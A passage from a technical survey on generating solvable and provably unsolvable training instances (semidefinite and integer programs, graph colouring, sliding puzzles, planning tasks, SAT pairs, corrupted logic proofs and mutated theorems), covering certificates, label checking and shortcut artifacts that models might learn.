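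Some infeasible semidefinite programs have no such certificate. A 2-by-2 matrix with entries p, q, q, r has no negative eigenvalues only if p and r are nonnegative and pr ≥ q². A matrix with no negative eigenvalues therefore cannot have p = 0 and q = −½, but with the same q, any positive p works, however small, if r is large enough. Liu and Pataki call such systems weakly infeasible. The preprocessing recognised all of the clean ones and none of the messy ones, and no other solver recognised more than 11 in 100 of either kind. The failures are partly numerical, since any program that rounds has difficulty with a system this close to feasible. *A New Extension of Chubanov's Method to Symmetric Cones* (2021) controls the closeness directly. Its generator plants one equation that no matrix with only positive eigenvalues can satisfy, and draws the smallest eigenvalue of that equation's coefficient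 matrix at random between 0 and an upper limit, which ranges from 0.1 down to 0.00001.

### When the unknowns must be whole numbers

Farkas weights can't refute a system that has fractional solutions. The equations x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1 and x₁ + x₃ = 1 have the solution ½, ½, ½, so no weighted sum of them is a contradiction. As with the Tseitin triangle, parity rules out a whole-number solution, because adding the equations gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 3. A generator can plant larger versions in the same way.

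Certificates for integer programs therefore need additional kinds of steps. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced the VIPR format, and *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) lists its three kinds of steps: adding up constraints, splitting into cases, and rounding. If x is a whole number, rounding turns x ≤ 2.5 into x ≤ 2. For example, take the four inequalities that come from all sign patterns over a and b. The two that contain a unnegated add up to 2a ≥ 1, which rounds to a ≥ 1. The other two add up to 2a ≤ 1, which rounds to a ≤ 0.

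Such certificates can be very long, because a solver may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that compact certificates for integer programs are not available. It adds that checking a certificate proves only that the program in the file is infeasible. The label can still be wrong if that program was translated incorrectly from the original problem, so the paper's framework also checks the input separately. The same kind of translation error can occur when someone presents an integer program to a language model as a story.

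Most work on generating integer programs tries to avoid infeasibility. *MILP-FBGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a real instance and a known solution. A neural network replaces some of the constraints, and the generator sets the right-hand sides high enough for the known solution to remain valid. If a new constraint has the left-hand side 3x₁ + x₂ and the solution is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the right-hand side must be at least 7. The generator also sets an upper limit on the right-hand side, because a constraint that every permitted value satisfies is useless. Keeping the known solution valid guarantees feasibility without solving the new instance, and all the generated instances were feasible.

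The older generator G2MILP has no such guarantee. On a workload-planning dataset, replacing 0.1% of the constraints left 16% of its instances feasible. On shipping problems, the feasible share fell from 96.4% to 57.1% as the share of replaced constraints rose from 1% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues need optimal solutions as labels, so they regard the infeasible instances as waste. These instances could be useful for teaching a model to recognise infeasibility, but a solver would first have to prove each one infeasible. They may also be rather easy, since the solver Gurobi took 71 seconds on average for G2MILP's workload instances, compared with 621 for the originals.

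Combining MILP-FBGen's feasible instances with infeasible ones from a Farkas generator would be risky, because a model could learn to tell the two generators apart. A better design would use the same left-hand sides for both labels and change only the right-hand sides, either to allow a known solution or to plant a contradiction.

### Planting a clique in a graph

A graph is 3-colourable if its points can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. The simplest obstacle is a four-clique, four points all joined to one another, which need four different colours. To make an infeasible graph, a generator can choose four points, draw the six edges between them and fill in the rest of the graph at random. Adding edges can't make the graph 3-colourable, so the label is certain, and the names of the four points are the certificate. To make a feasible graph,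 the generator colours the points first and draws edges only between points of different colours.

Four-cliques are rare in sparse random graphs. One with 100 points and 235 edges contains 0.045 of them on average. A model trained on planted cliques could therefore get almost every label right by looking for a clique. A four-clique does prove that a graph cannot be three-coloured, so this shortcut goes wrong only when it treats a graph without one as colourable. For example, a ring of five points, all joined to a sixth in the middle, has no four-clique, but it needs four colours because the odd ring takes three and the middle point must differ from all of them.

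The Hajós construction combines two graphs that are not 3-colourable into a new one where the obstacle to colouring is less obvious. It removes the edge a–b from one graph and c–d from the other, merges a with c, and adds an edge from b to d. In any 3-colouring of the result, b and d would have different colours, so at least one of them would differ in colour from the merged point. Its removed edge could then be restored, giving a 3-colouring of one of the original graphs, which is impossible. Combining two four-cliques this way gives a graph with seven points, 11 edges and no four-clique. Repeating the construction produces larger obstacles, and the proof grows with them, much as in Serrano and colleagues' backwards resolution.

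### Sliding tiles and dominoes

The 15-puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty space in a 4-by-4 frame, and the player slides tiles into the empty space to put them in order. The original challenge in 1880 was to solve the puzzle starting with tiles 14 and 15 swapped. Conrad recounts in *The 15-Puzzle (and Rubik's Cube)* that many people announced a solution but either couldn't demonstrate it in public or had misunderstood the task.

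The 15 puzzle has no solution when only tiles 14 and 15 are exchanged. Each slide swaps the empty space with a tile. To return to its corner, the empty space must move up as often as down and left as often as right, so the total number of swaps is even. Exchanging 14 and 15 takes one swap, and no rearrangement can come from both an even and an odd number of swaps.

By the same argument, swapping two tiles turns any solvable board into an unsolvable one. If the new board were also solvable, a player could slide from the old board to the solved position, then reverse the new board's solution to reach the new board. The empty space would end where it started, so the number of slides would be even, but an even number of slides cannot produce a single swap.

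Conrad also proves the converse, that slides can reach every even rearrangement. With the empty space in the corner, exactly half of the 1,307,674,368,000 arrangements are therefore solvable, and a generator can label any of them without a search. It starts at a tile, moves to the tile in that tile's target position, and repeats until it returns to the first tile. A chain of *k* tiles counts as *k* − 1 swaps, and the board is solvable exactly when the total over all chains is even. One of Conrad's examples has a chain of 13 tiles and a chain of two, which gives 12 + 1 = 13 swaps, so the board is unsolvable.

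This generator leaves few artifacts. Both classes contain the same tiles, and each tile is equally likely to be in each position. Knowing where 13 of the 15 tiles are doesn't help, since the last two can go in either order and exactly one order is solvable. A rule that predicts the label better than chance must use the positions of at least 14 tiles.

The drawback is that parity alone decides every instance, so a model could learn to compute it and learn nothing about proving infeasibility elsewhere. Parity also seems difficult to learn. One of Peng and colleagues' models detected none of the unsolvable 3-by-3 puzzles before training and 15.8% after. Tests of language models on this puzzle don't always include unsolvable boards. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a prompt stating that the puzzle is guaranteed to be solvable.

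Covering a chessboard with dominoes after removing two squares gives a similarly balanced family of puzzles. Each domino covers one black and one white square. If the two removed squares have the same colour, 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, so 31 dominoes can't cover them. If the removed squares have different colours, a covering always exists. There are 992 infeasible choices and 1,024 feasible ones, few enough for a model to memorise, so training would also need boards of other sizes.

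Most puzzles have no rule that determines whether any given instance is solvable. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) trained a neural network on existing puzzles and used it to generate 50,000 new ones, of which 77.4% were solvable. Deleting a single interior wall would make about 94% of the unsolvable puzzles solvable, raising the solvable share to 98.7%. These puzzles therefore have solvable twins that differ by one wall, but each one had to be checked to establish this. The network had given the walls responsible a median probability of 0.45, compared with 0.93 for the other interior walls of the same puzzles, so a model might learn to spot the unlikely wall instead of working out that a box gets stuck.

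### Planning tasks with an unreachable goal

A planning task describes each state by the facts that are true in it. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which add or delete facts. A generator can make a goal unreachable by having the starting state break an invariant, as the missing truck does in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tasks, or by weakening the actions.

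*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) does the latter for a different purpose. The goal in its tasks describes a state that should never occur, such as an application that is both approved and escalated, so making the task unsolvable repairs the system. The permitted edits are adding a precondition to an action, removing a fact from those it adds, and adding a fact to those it deletes. None of these can create a new plan, so an unsolvable task stays unsolvable after further edits, just as an unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable when clauses are added.

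Their fastest method picks the goal fact that the fewest actions can add, and removes that effect from all of these actions. The fact is false at the start and no action can make it true, so no search is needed to label the task unsolvable. This worked on all 90 of their tasks. But these instances are very easy, because a model only has to check whether any action adds each goal fact. An edit that blocks an earlier step is harder to notice. In many of the standard planning tasks, one edit was enough to make the task unsolvable if it removed a fact that every plan needs at some point, and such a fact can be many steps away from the goal.

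Blocking only the known plans does not reliably make a planning task unsolvable. When Pozanco and colleagues computed ten plans for each task and found the fewest edits that blocked all ten, the task remained solvable in 50 of 90 cases. This is direct evidence against infeasibility labels based on a few observed runs, such as labels assigned after removing the tools that every successful agent used.

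Automatic edits can also make a task unsolvable by adding absurd preconditions, which a model could learn to look for. One of the search methods disabled actions in a world of stacked blocks by requiring block d to stand on itself. Another edit required an instrument to be calibrated before the only action that calibrates it. Pozanco and colleagues suggest restricting the permitted edits. A generator could also add equally absurd preconditions to solvable tasks, on actions that the solution doesn't need.

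### Certificates for unsolvable planning tasks

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, define a certificate as a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. A plan would have to leave the set to reach a goal, so none exists. For the delivery without a truck, the set could be all states in which the destination city has no truck and the parcel is not at its address. Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states qualifies.

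That set can be astronomically large, so the certificate has to describe it with a formula. Eriksson and colleagues identify types of formula for which a program can check the three properties in time polynomial in the size of the task and the formula. They modified an existing planner to produce certificates and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks. In its better configuration, the ordinary planner proved 223 tasks unsolvable, the certifying version produced certificates for 191, and a separate program verified 155 of these within four hours each. The software was a first prototype, but the results show that this route may yield few checked labels for demanding tasks. A generator that plants a broken invariant can supply the set of states along with the task, so nobody has to search for it.

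Later certificates cover more types of task. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) proves that no plan costs less than a given bound, using an invariant that also tracks the cost so far. This gives another way to make infeasible instances. If the cheapest plan for a task costs 12, the same task with a budget of 11 has no solution. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, handle actions that take time and can overlap. They warn that in practice certificates of unsolvability are exponentially long unless the people designing the certificates are very careful.

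The 2016 Unsolvability International Planning Competition gave points only for correctly identifying unsolvable tasks, so without a penalty, a planner that always answered "unsolvable" would have won. The organisers mixed in solvable tasks and disqualified a planner from an entire domain if it wrongly reported even one task as unsolvable. A planner could also answer "unknown". Ideally, each domain would have no obvious syntactic difference between solvable and unsolvable tasks, and some solvable tasks would be hard, so that difficulty alone would not reveal the answer. According to *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), each of that planner's three versions proved more tasks unsolvable than any rival.

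## Changing one detail of a solvable instance

Generators can also make solvable and unsolvable instances look alike by producing them in pairs that differ by a single edit. Any rule that uses only features the edit doesn't change, such as the number of clauses, their lengths or how often each variable occurs, must give both members of a pair the same answer, so it scores exactly 50%. Counting clauses would label all the SATLIB formulas correctly, but only half of the instances in these pairs.

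Selsam, Lamm and colleagues designed their training data around this argument in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). They point out that it's easy to produce formulas whose labels a network can predict perfectly from crude statistics, and that a network trained on these formulas would probably fail on formulas from other sources.

### Adding clauses until the formula has no solution

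Their generator is called SR(*n*), where *n* is the number of variables. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random clause. Its length varies, with an average a little over four literals, and each literal is negated or not with equal probability.
2. Add the clause to the formula and use an exact solver, MiniSat, to find out whether the formula still has a solution.
3. Repeat until a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable. This formula is the UNSAT member of the pair.
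4. Negate one literal of that last clause. The result is the SAT member.

The SAT member always has a solution. Let C be the last clause and F the clauses before it. F has a solution, since otherwise the generator would have stopped earlier. This solution makes every literal in C false, because F and C together have no solution. Negating one of these literals makes it true, so the same solution satisfies both F and the edited clause.

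For example, suppose the generator has drawn three clauses:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c)

The first two clauses force a to be true, and the third then forces c to be true, while b can have either value. If the next clause is (not a or not c), no solution remains. Negating its first literal gives (a or not c), and setting all three variables to true then satisfies all four clauses.

Certifying the SAT label takes no extra work, because MiniSat has already found a solution of F. The UNSAT label depends on the solver.

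The proof works only for the last clause. If the unsatisfiable formula above also contained (b or c), changing that clause to (not b or c) would leave the formula unsatisfiable, because the other four clauses contradict each other. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) starts from an UNSAT formula and edits a randomly chosen clause, so it needs MiniSat to check the result. The procedure tries negating a literal, replacing a literal and deleting a clause, in that order, and stops once the formula has a solution. Deletion leaves a small artifact because the satisfiable formula is then one clause shorter than the unsatisfiable one.

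### What NeuroSAT learned from the pairs

Selsam and colleagues trained a graph neural network, NeuroSAT, on millions of SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables, using the label as the only feedback. On new formulas with 40 variables, its accuracy was 85% overall, 96% on UNSAT formulas and 73% on SAT ones. The two members of a pair differed in one literal out of about a thousand. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input as a sequence, could not beat 50% even on its own training set. This fits the argument that the pairs leave no easy statistics to exploit, although an LSTM may also be badly suited to formulas.

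NeuroSAT mostly learned to search for solutions. It starts by predicting "unsatisfiable" with low confidence, then switches abruptly to "satisfiable" with high confidence if it finds a solution. Selsam and colleagues could read a satisfying assignment from its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. On an unsatisfiable formula, it keeps predicting "unsatisfiable" with low confidence however long it runs. The 96% is therefore poor evidence that the network can recognise contradictions, because it answers "unsatisfiable" whenever its search fails.

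In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025), Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues explicitly used the same default, counting every formula without a found solution as unsatisfiable. One of their networks found solutions for 68.8% of satisfiable SR formulas with 40 variables. Since no network can find a solution that doesn't exist, this rule labels every unsatisfiable formula correctly. The overall accuracy is 84.4%, almost exactly NeuroSAT's score, even though the network can't refute a formula.

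This default causes false reports of infeasibility. NeuroSAT classified 27% of the satisfiable formulas as unsatisfiable, so about 22% of its "unsatisfiable" answers in a balanced test set were wrong.

Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, looked inside the trained network and found quantities already used in hand-written search methods. One is a variable's support, the number of clauses that would become false if the variable changed its value. They also compared the network with WalkSAT, a classic method that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in a violated clause. WalkSAT, too, returns "UNSAT" if it runs out of steps.

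NeuroSAT's search also worked on other problems. Selsam and colleagues translated graph problems such as colouring into formulas, and NeuroSAT solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones. They left out the 2,312 unsatisfiable formulas, so this test can't show whether any ability to recognise infeasibility transferred too. Mojžíšek and colleagues cite a review in which networks trained on SR pairs transferred better to other kinds of formulas than networks trained on data from other generators. This is a good reason to use pairs, but a network can transfer well by being good at finding solutions, even if it can't recognise infeasibility.

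The architecture may partly explain the missing refutations. *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability* (2019) argues that graph neural networks can't imitate solvers that simplify the formula as they search, because the network's graph stays fixed. The same architecture can detect small planted contradictions, as NeuroUNSAT did, but that requires much less than a general refutation.

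Transformers that write out their steps don't have this limitation. In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024), Pan, Ganesh and colleagues trained small transformers on the steps of a solver, including its guesses, deductions and backtracking. On one-edit pairs with 6 to 10 variables, the model trained on pairs was 99.88% accurate, and the model trained on unpaired random formulas was 99.99% accurate. Pairing therefore seems to matter much less when the training data include the steps for refuting a formula. But the unpaired formulas were already balanced between the two labels and had nearly the same number of clauses per variable, so few crude statistics could predict their labels. Accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than the models had seen in training.

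Zhang and colleagues tested 12 language models, the newest of them GPT-5, and found that most tended to call formulas satisfiable, the opposite of NeuroSAT's default. On one-edit pairs with 25 or more variables, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%, so they also counted how often a model labeled *both* members of a pair correctly. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses at random on each formula scores 25%. Models without reasoning training typically scored below 20% from 25 variables upwards, while GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables. At 50 variables GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished. Current models may do much better, but the pair score would still reveal a bias toward either answer.

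### Breaking one axiom in a proof

In a system of rules, the corresponding edit is to remove or alter an axiom so that a conclusion no longer follows. This fails if the conclusion has another proof that doesn't use that axiom. Suppose that Alice is a cat and has fur, that cats are mammals, and that anything with fur is a mammal. If the generator deletes "Alice is a cat", it can still prove "Alice is a mammal" from the fact that she has fur. The generator can keep deleting rules until no proof is left, or it can build the rules so that there is only one proof.

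Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the second route in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* Their generator, ScaleLogic, starts from a conclusion and invents premises from which it follows, then premises for those premises, until the proof tree reaches a chosen depth. Each new premise uses a word that occurs nowhere else, so every statement has exactly one derivation. By default, the generator builds four such trees, leaves one intact, and corrupts one randomly chosen axiom in each of the others. The model gets all the facts and rules in shuffled order, along with the four conclusions, and has to name the one that follows.

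The generator corrupts an axiom by deleting it or, if the logic includes "not", sometimes by reversing one statement in it. For example, "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird" can become "if Alice is not a mammal, then Alice is not a bird". A proof that needs the original rule then fails, because Alice is a mammal and the new rule applies only to non-mammals.

Rules with "or" need extra care because "Alice is a cat or a dog" does not prove that she is a cat. The generator either adds an axiom that she is not a dog or makes both possibilities lead to the same conclusion. It also adds as many as five distracting rules. Each has only new words in its premises, its conclusions or both, so it can't repair a broken proof.

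To confirm the labels, Wang and colleagues used Z3 to check 1,000 problems from each configuration, testing whether the intact conclusion follows and the other three do not. Every problem passed. With no failures in 1,000, the error rate in any one configuration is probably below about 0.3%. This tests the generator rather than each training problem, but the construction already gives a reason to trust the labels.

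Several controls are meant to prevent shortcuts. The properties are random five-letter strings such as "abcde", so knowledge about real cats doesn't help. The generator reassigns names and strings for every problem, and it chooses the axiom to corrupt uniformly at random, so a model can't use position in the tree to identify it. It also shuffles the axioms and the conclusions.

Some traces of the change probably remain. If the logic has "not" but no "or", an intact tree uses each string either always with "not" or always without it, so a string that appears both ways points to a corrupted axiom. To use this clue, a model would still have to work out which conclusion depends on that axiom, which is much of the work of solving the instance legitimately.

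Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the correct conclusion and 0 otherwise. The number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the proof depth. With only "if-then" rules, the exponent was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps. In the richest logic, which also has "and", "not", "or" and rules about everyone, the exponent was 2.60, so doubling the depth took about six times as many steps. Starting with shallow proofs and gradually moving to deeper ones lowered the exponent for this logic to 2.30.

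Training on the richest logic at depth 14 also raised the model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.39% to 60.05%. The table compares different kinds of training at depth 8, each with the same number of training sequences.

| Training | Accuracy on new ScaleLogic problems | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.35% | 49.39% |
| Imitating correct proofs | 97.30% | 24.08% |
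| Reinforcement learning, random reward | 32.17% | 48.06% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for answer format only | 37.43% | 49.36% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for correct answers | 90.30% | 55.72% |

Rewarding correct answers was the only training method that improved the benchmark average. Imitation produced the highest accuracy on the generator's own problems but severely reduced performance elsewhere, so that accuracy is a poor guide to what else a model has gained or lost. The benchmark average also depended on the number of broken proofs per problem. It was 52.5% with one unprovable conclusion beside the provable one and 55.7% with three, but rose only another 0.6 points with five.

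The model also seems to have learned to prove things rather than to spot corrupted trees. A program checked the written reasoning behind 1,768 correct answers. Of the asserted statements, 94.6% followed from the axioms, and in 89.4% of the answers the earlier statements implied the chosen conclusion. However, accuracy falls to chance at about three times the depth of the training problems.

The design has a serious gap for teaching a model to report infeasibility. The prompt states that exactly one conclusion follows, so "none of them" is never the right answer. A model can find the intact proof and ignore the broken ones, even though three quarters of the conclusions are unprovable. Wang and colleagues were studying how training scales with proof depth, so the gap didn't matter for their purpose. It would be easy to adapt the generator to corrupt all four trees in some problems and offer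 "none" as an answer.

### What the pairs cost

Each edited instance needs checking unless a proof covers the edit, as one does for ScaleLogic's trees. SR(*n*) also needs a solver for every UNSAT formula. *Neural heuristics for SAT solving* (2020) reports that MiniSat solves SR formulas in 0.007 seconds at 30 variables, 0.137 at 110 and 3.406 at 150. Solving a million 150-variable formulas once each would take 39 days on one processor.

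The generator can skip most solver calls while the formula is growing if it keeps the last solution found. It then needs the solver only when a new clause violates that solution, which happens for roughly one clause in ten. It can't skip the final proof that no solution exists, so the method can't produce UNSAT formulas that are too hard for the solver. According to Shoham and colleagues, this is why NeuroSAT's training formulas were so small.

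The order of the clauses can also reveal the label. As the proof for the SAT member shows, every solution of F violates the original last clause and satisfies the edited one. Anyone who knows which clause came last can therefore find one solution of the other clauses and check whether it satisfies the last one. If it does, the formula is SAT, and if it doesn't, the formula is UNSAT. In the example, setting a, b and c to true satisfies the first three clauses but violates (not a or not c), which gives the answer UNSAT without any attempt to refute the formula.

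A model might learn an even simpler shortcut, which is to compare the signs in the last clause with those in the rest of the formula. In the first three clauses of the example, a appears more often without "not" than with it, and c appears only without it. The last clause of the unsatisfiable formula negates both variables, while the edited clause negates only c. NeuroSAT couldn't use either shortcut, because the order of the clauses has no effect on its answer. A language model reads the clauses in order, so the generator has to shuffle them before writing them out.

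All the pairs lie at the boundary of feasibility, even after shuffling. Removing one clause from the UNSAT member makes it solvable. In the SAT member, every variable in the edited clause has the same value in all solutions, so even the feasible formulas are tightly constrained. The test formulas of Mojžíšek and colleagues average 228 clauses at 40 variables and 2,152 at 400, or 5.7 and 5.4 clauses per variable. Random formulas near the boundary tend to be the hardest for their size, which makes them useful for training. But a training set made only of such pairs contains no feasible formulas with few constraints and no infeasible ones with many separate faults.

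Changing the number of clauses in only one member would bring back the clause-counting shortcut. A generator could instead add the same clauses to both members, as long as the SAT member's known solution satisfies them. Both labels would remain correct, and the formulas would still differ in one literal. However, that solution would still violate only one clause of the UNSAT member. A formula with two contradictions that share no clauses can't belong to a one-edit pair, because editing a single clause can repair at most one contradiction.

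## Turning provable theorems into false ones

ScaleLogic makes a conclusion unprovable by corrupting one of the axioms it depends on. In ordinary mathematics the axioms stay fixed, so a generator has to edit the theorem instead. There are plenty of theorems to edit, but the results are hard to label because an edited theorem may be false, still true, or neither provable nor refutable.

### Why a failed proof attempt is not a label

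A solver can try all 32 assignments of a formula with five variables, but a search for a proof can't try every candidate because proofs have no maximum length. A search that finds no proof therefore rules out only the ones it tried. No program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

Proof searches can succeed after a very long time. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used language models to write proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. Successful attempts took up to 95 hours and produced up to 7,124 lines of proof. If someone had stopped the longest one after 90 hours and labelled the problem unprovable, the label would have been wrong.

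A checked proof of the negation is much stronger evidence that a statement S has no proof. If Lean has accepted a proof of "not S", then a proof of S would give a contradiction. So S has no proof of any length if the logic is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. Consistency remains an assumption, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. But an inconsistent logic would prove every statement, so the labels of the true theorems would be worthless too.

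Bugs in the provers are a more practical worry. *Nitpick* (Blanchette, 2010) describes a tool that found counterexamples to five formulas that two automatic provers had supposedly proved. The counterexamples revealed three bugs in the provers, and one of the provers also exposed a bug in Nitpick. Proof assistants such as Lean limit the risk by having a small program recheck each finished proof.

Most theorems claim that something holds for every x, so the certificate can be a single value of x with a proof that the claim fails for it.

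### Mutants for testing counterexample finders

Isabelle, another proof assistant, has included tools that search for counterexamples for more than twenty years. Blanchette notes that most "theorems" people first enter seem to be false, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption. The first of these tools, Quickcheck, tries random values. Its developers needed false statements to tune it, so in 2004 Berghofer and Nipkow made some by mutating proved theorems (*Random testing in Isabelle/HOL*). They either swapped two parts of the same type or replaced a symbol with another of the same type.

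One of their theorems is that, for lists, ys followed by xs equals zs followed by xs exactly when ys = zs. One exchange turns this into "ys = zs exactly when xs followed by zs equals ys followed by xs". That is false, since ys = zs = [1] and xs = [2] give [2, 1] and [1, 2]. Another exchange gives "ys followed by xs equals ys exactly when zs followed by xs equals zs". This mutant is still true, because both halves mean that xs is empty.

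Berghofer and Nipkow mutated every theorem in Isabelle's theory of lists. Quickcheck failed to refute 1,509 mutants with ten tries per mutant and values of size 1, but only 786 with 100 tries and sizes up to 10. Labelling every mutant that passed the weaker test as true would therefore have produced at least 723 wrong labels. More tries and larger values hardly reduced the number further, but some of the remaining mutants may still be false and have only large counterexamples.

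Blanchette later ran three tools on 200 mutants from each of 12 theories, with ten seconds per mutant. Refute and Nitpick look for small finite structures in which the statement fails. Nitpick considers only natural numbers below some limit and treats the rest as unknown, so it can usually refute a claim about all natural numbers but not confirm one. The table shows how many mutants each tool refuted.

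| Theory | Quickcheck | Refute | Nitpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 78 | 3 | 117 |
| Maps | 19 | 103 | 157 |
| Sets | 17 | 149 | 151 |
| Maclaurin series | 43 | 0 | 26 |
| Ordinals | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| All 12 theories (2,400 mutants) | 368 (15%) | 543 (23%) | 1,243 (52%) |

Most of the mutants are false, so even Nitpick probably failed to refute many of them. Its success also varied by subject. A training set made from its counterexamples would contain 157 false statements about maps but only 12 about ordinals, although both theories supplied the same number of mutants.

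More time would have made little difference, and a second tool doesn't necessarily add much. In *Counterexample Generation for Higher-Order Logic*, Bulwahn (2013) allowed thirty seconds per mutant and found almost all counterexamples within four seconds. On 400 mutants of theorems about greatest common divisors, a newer version of Quickcheck refuted 228, Nitpick refuted 216, and together they refuted 239.

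### Dropping a hypothesis

Removing a condition from a theorem imitates a mistake that people really make. Two theorems that Bulwahn discusses show why the result still needs checking:

1. If *n* is positive, the first element of a list of *n* copies of x is x.
2. If *n* is positive, removing the first element from a list of *n* copies of x leaves *n* − 1 copies of x.

Dropping "*n* is positive" adds only the case *n* = 0, where the list is empty. Functions in Isabelle always return something, so the "first element" of an empty list is some fixed value. That value can't be both 0 and 1, so at least one of x = 0 and x = 1 is a counterexample, and the first statement is now false.

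The second statement remains true because its hypothesis was redundant. Isabelle defines the result of removing an element from an empty list as the empty list, and 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so both sides are empty lists.

Bulwahn wrote a tool that looks for such redundant hypotheses by removing them and running Quickcheck. A counterexample proves that the hypothesis was needed. If Quickcheck finds none, the hypothesis is only probably redundant. Bulwahn checked the candidates by hand and found that some were necessary.

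*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same edit to produce training data for language models. It starts from a theorem in Lean of the form "for every x, if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)". Dropping H₁ leaves "for every x, if H₂(x), then C(x)". A counterexample is an x for which H₂ holds and C does not.

Li and colleagues started with 321,929 theorems, including library theorems and intermediate steps from proofs that language models had written for competition problems. Mutating them took less than a second per theorem on average and produced 575,039 candidates. About 61% of the candidates come from proof steps for PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems, so they are less varied than their number suggests. The models stopped improving about halfway through the training data, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that much of it is redundant.

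Before dropping anything, the generator deletes hypotheses that the existing proof never uses, since the theorem holds without them. This filter misses hypotheses that the existing proof uses but a different proof could avoid. Bulwahn gives the example of a theorem about pairing up the elements of lists. It assumes that the lists have equal length, and its proof relies heavily on this, but it also holds when the lengths differ. The filter would keep that assumption, and dropping it would produce a true statement. Li and colleagues therefore call their mutated statements candidates and treat one as refuted only once Lean has verified a counterexample.

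### Two rewards for a counterexample

During training, one model (Qwen3 8B) proposes a counterexample in words, and another (DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B) tries to prove in Lean that it works. Both models are then fine-tuned on the successful attempts, and the process repeats. At first, hard problems yield no successful attempts to learn from.

Li and colleagues add a second, easier target to get some signal from these problems. Any counterexample must violate the dropped hypothesis H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A verified proof that the proposed value violates H₁ earns a reward of 0.2, and a verified proof that it satisfies H₂ and violates C earns 0.8. The rewards serve as weights in the next round of fine-tuning.

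One of the paper's examples concerns a sequence of integers in which x(*n*) = x(*n* − 1) − x(*n* − 2) + x(*n* − 3) − x(*n* − 4) from *n* = 5 onwards. The theorem assumes that x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) ≠ 420, and concludes that x(14) ≠ 523. By the rule, x(14) = x(13) − 375 + 211 + 267 = x(13) + 103. Dropping the hypothesis x(13) ≠ 420 makes the theorem false, because x(13) can then be 420, which gives x(14) = 523. Proving x(13) = 420 earns the smaller reward, and proving everything else, including x(14) = 523, earns the larger one.

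An earlier draft of the paper stated this target incorrectly. It required a sequence with x(14) ≠ 523, which agrees with the theorem's conclusion instead of refuting it. One model answered with a sequence in which x(14) = 0, which met the target without disproving the theorem. Lean can't catch such an error because it checks only the statement it receives. The corrected paper does not mention repeating the experiments, so its results may partly reflect the wrong target.

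With that caveat, the gains are substantial. The table shows how many problems the models solved at the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Problems | Best other model | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from textbooks | 1,058 | 127 | 222 |
| Faulty steps in attempted proofs | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 |
| Faulty translations of theorems into Lean | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 |

The other models were 2025 provers and general models such as DeepSeek-R1, so current systems might do far better. The textbook problems are probably the best test of transfer, because they don't come from mutated theorems.

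Models trained with both rewards solved about 49% of 3,000 mutated statements held out for validation on the first attempt, compared with 43% for the main reward alone. Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from better proof writing. The untrained pair solved 26.2% of these problems. Using the trained model only to propose counterexamples raised this to 30.9%, while using it only to write proofs raised it to 47.2%. The prover often ignored the proposed counterexample and either proved the statement with a different value or failed, so the rewards sometimes gave the proposer misleading feedback.

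### Edits that keep a theorem true, and edits in plain English

A training set also needs edited theorems that are still true, because a model could learn to recognise the editing if every edited theorem were false. *Alchemy* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) generates such theorems with two kinds of edit. Its example starts from "if a + b > c + d and m > 0, then m(a + b) > m(c + d)".

The first edit replaces part of the statement with something equivalent. Since u > v exactly when eᵘ > eᵛ, the conclusion can become e^(m(a + b)) > e^(m(c + d)). The second replaces an assumption with others that imply it. For example, "a > c and b > d" can replace a + b > c + d. To prove the new theorem, the generator reverses the edit and reuses the old proof. Lean checks each new proof, and the generator discards any theorem whose proof fails. This process expanded Lean's library Mathlib from 110,657 theorems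 to 6,326,649.

Replacing parts of a statement with equivalents preserves its label, whether true or false, so a generator could apply the same replacement to a theorem and the false version made from it to make both look equally edited. Strengthening an assumption, however, can make a false statement true. For example, "If a + b > c + d, then a > c" is false, as a = 0, b = 5, c = d = 1 shows, but replacing its assumption with the stronger "a > c and b > d" makes it true.

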